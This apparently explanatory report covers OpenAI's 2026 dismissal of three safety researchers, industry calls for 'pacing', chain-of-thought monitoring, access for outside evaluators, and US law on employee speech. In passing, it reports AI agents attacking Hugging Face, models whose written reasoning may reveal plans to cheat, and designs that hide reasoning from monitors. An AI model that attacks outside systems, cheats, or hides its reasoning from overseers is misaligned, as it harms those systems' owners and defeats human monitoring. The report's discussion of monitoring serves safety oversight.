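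The companies' leaders had also held similar views before July. Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause on 4 June. Six days later, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Altman had called for global regulation in 2023, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had argued for years for international cooperation on AI. Amodei and Pachocki both signed the July statement, so they did not need convincing. The same worries more likely led to both their signatures and their September calls.

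The statement's effect on language is easier to see. Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the signers' website, and Altman and the state legislators used almost the same words. The phrase let executives support slower development without supporting a pause, which Amodei still opposed. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, endorsed the petition and argued that society needed time to adapt.

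The signers may also have made it easier for OpenAI's management to speak out, since hundreds of its staff had already done so. Altman may have replied to Amodei sooner or more warmly as a result. But the September calls and the White House accord would probably have happened at about the same time without the statement, given the Hugging Face incident and the speed of AI progress.

As the phrase spread, its meaning became looser. The signers had wanted tools that could slow every leading developer at once. By November, "pacing" could also mean a six-week delay that one company chose for itself.

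## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the law on staff speech

In October 2026, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that credits Wang with coining the term "pacing". OpenAI had just dismissed the three safety researchers for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. They denied it and suspected that the real reason was their outspokenness or their work with outside researchers. OpenAI has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell who is right. US law probably gives AI staff in California good protection for signing a policy letter, less for criticising their employer, and very little for sharing technical details with an outsider, which OpenAI suspected the three of doing.

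### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Balesni helped start Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, the steps it writes out before it answers. These steps may reveal that the model is planning to cheat. OpenAI's researchers used chains of thought to investigate how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

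In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with co-authors including Wang and leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper called chains of thought a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and said developers should preserve them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. The paper was close to a joint employee statement, since staff of competing companies were publicly making this request of developers, including their own employers. The request was easy to support at the time because writing out the reasoning also made models better at mathematics and coding.

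By the summer of 2026, meeting the request might have required AI companies to give up new designs that their workers were discussing, which could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning.

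Balesni says he discussed this proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with the Redwood scientist, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Like pacing, the proposal would have put a company that acted alone at a disadvantage, and an agreement between rivals would probably have carried an antitrust risk. This proposal had the added difficulty that people from different companies can hardly negotiate limits on model designs without discussing those designs, which are among AI companies' most closely guarded secrets.

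### From the leak inquiry to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak.

OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named the Redwood scientist as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The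 Redwood scientist denies being the source of any confidential information in The Information's article.

METR had already hired him as a contractor to help analyse the records in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation and communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

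### What each side says

OpenAI gave its side in replies to reporters and in a public statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers gave theirs in their letter, interviews and posts on X.

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once | They never shared confidential information outside the company | What the information was and who received it |
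| Korbak's contact with METR | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | OpenAI told Korbak orally that this was the reason | What he did wrong |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but its use was not the sole reason | Leaders cited the disappearing messages, which are a basic security practice | What the missing messages said |
| An executive's e-mail | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI told Wang this was the reason. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |
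| The article in The Information | The company has not publicly named the source | They were not the source | Who was |
| Raising safety concerns | This played no part | Korbak believes it was the real reason | How OpenAI reached its decision |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak gave his view of the motive for the dismissals. He added that OpenAI had put nothing in writing. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni thought the company had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

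OpenAI also said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their letter. The three had heard rumours of an allegation about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI never raised it with them. OpenAI has not said whether the memo allegation was the breach it meant. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

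Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though the meetings were simultaneous. The timing proves little, since one investigation could find three different violations and end on a single afternoon. OpenAI's explanation to Wang is harder to defend. If the company had no problem with her access to the executive's e-mail, it must have objected to how she used it or to something else, and it hasn't said which.

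OpenAI may still have acted in good faith. The inquiry followed a press leak, and an employer that finds disappearing messages between its staff and the suspected leaker can't check what the messages contained. But the researchers came under suspicion because they talked to outsiders, which was part of their work. So even a sincere inquiry was likely to affect people doing cross-company safety work the most, especially if the rules were unclear. According to the letter, staff were developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.

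OpenAI almost certainly did not dismiss the three researchers for supporting pacing. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Pachocki. Curi describes the AI companies' policies on what researchers may post on X as largely freewheeling. OpenAI seems to have tolerated public argument more readily than private contact with outside experts.

### The letter and the effect on colleagues

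The three published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies with responsibility for safety, and made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models. As long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further.
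3. It should keep an open culture between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the recommendations. An unnamed research leader had written to staff that the company "strongly" agreed, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The second recommendation would burden OpenAI the most, because it would limit what the company may build. OpenAI replied that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment "including from OpenAI". It did not promise to give up any design on its own, so it could agree with the letter without acting before its rivals did.

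Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. OpenAI answered that critical debate happens there every day and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. Nobody has published a survey or count showing how common the fear is, and the public accounts of it come mainly from the three researchers. But their claim is plausible, because employees who don't know why their colleagues were fired will probably avoid anything that might have been the reason. Even so, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic were still describing their doubts about unreleased models to Axios in November.

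Wang urged OpenAI's employees to "take a stand now". The letter ended by repeating "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan of the November 2023 staff campaign to reinstate Sam Altman. No comparable public protest by current staff is known to have followed. Unlike in 2023, staff had no financial reason to protest, and they would have risked their jobs for three people whose conduct they could not check.

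Democratic congressman Greg Casar said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists. The three researchers do not claim to have reported OpenAI to any authority, so they were not whistleblowers in the usual legal sense.

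### What access outside evaluators received

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. The researchers' letter came out that day, so it can hardly have caused the change.

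On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff got company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, as it did in METR's November report. METR may question the redactions in public. Other evaluators get less access, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that was still on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

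OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's inclusion meant that the researchers' most specific fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, had not come true. OpenAI offered access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

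If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

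Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to work more closely with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. OpenAI has therefore carried out the first recommendation only in part. The letter may have made it more awkward to leave METR out, but OpenAI had promised evaluators access before the dismissals and had signed the White House accord, which also required outside assessment.

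Anthropic has gone further on the third recommendation by telling its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architecture (a model's internal design). That gives staff a clear rule, but it keeps METR from seeing the designs that would show whether a company is building models whose reasoning nobody can read.

### The law on dismissing people for what they say

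An American private employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that reason. The researchers would therefore have to show that OpenAI dismissed them for a forbidden reason, and OpenAI would not have to prove that they broke a rule.

The First Amendment does not bind private employers, so an OpenAI employee cannot rely on it against the company as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

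Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Their action must concern their interests as employees, such as pay, discipline or safety at work. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a Texas paper company stopped workers from handing out a union newsletter on its property. The newsletter urged them to oppose adding a limit on union power to the state constitution and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court sided with the workers, reasoning that employees may also try to improve their conditions by appealing to legislators. But it added that the act does not cover activity too remotely connected to their interests as employees.

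The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others for the employer. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. The act would not protect Pachocki and other executives who signed the July statement. It might still protect a researcher who leads a technical project but has no authority over colleagues.

The National Labor Relations Board's process can be slow. SpaceX dismissed several employees in June 2022 after they circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour. One of them filed a complaint with the board that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Criticizing Elon Musk got SpaceX employees fired, complaint to NLRB says* (2022). The board's regional director did not issue a formal complaint against the company until January 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s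 SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024), and a judge still had to consider its allegations. The board can order reinstatement and back pay but generally not punitive damages.

Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code also forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. In 1979 the state's supreme court held that political activity includes supporting a cause, not just a party or candidate. The sections protect employees even if they act alone, and they cover supervisors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, but staff in other states may have no equivalent law.

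### Signing, criticising and sharing

A current employee who signs a letter asking the government for an AI policy has a strong claim to protection in California, because petitioning a government is clearly political. Federal protection for the same letter is doubtful. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* acted together, but they wrote about the risk of losing control of AI, not about their jobs. If they had argued that automated research threatened their own jobs, their case would have been more like *Eastex*. The 2024 Right to Warn letter dealt more directly with working conditions, since its signers objected to contracts that their employers made staff accept.

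Public criticism of an employer is harder to classify. The OpenAI employees who supported California's SB 1047, which the company opposed, were taking part in politics, so state law probably protected them. An engineer who only calls the company's products dangerous has a weaker claim. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but did not mention their labour dispute.

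Employees are safer criticising how their company treats its staff if they do it together. Current OpenAI employees who jointly protested against the three dismissals, or asked for clear rules on talking to evaluators, would probably have had more federal protection than the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, because they would have been writing about discipline and the rules they work under. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns also forbids retaliation and recognises the right to report to the labour board and other agencies.

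Employees have the least protection when they share technical details with an outside researcher. Federal labour law does not generally give them a right to disclose trade secrets, and California's political-activity law does not stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality rule that applies to everyone. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but it does not cover disclosure to a researcher at a nonprofit. An employee who wants to consult such a researcher needs the employer's permission, preferably in writing.

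Balesni says he had permission, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Even if both are right, they could still lose a case, because a company can usually legally dismiss an employee it sincerely but wrongly believes leaked its secrets. The researchers would need evidence that OpenAI dismissed them for something the law protects, such as speech about working conditions, and warnings about AI's danger to the public do not clearly count as that. California's whistleblower rules for safety staff might cover some warnings they gave to managers, but not messages to an outside researcher.

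None of the three is known to have brought a legal claim. They would normally have six months to file a charge with the labour board, until around the end of March 2027. A lawsuit could take much longer, but it might force OpenAI to produce the findings of its investigation.
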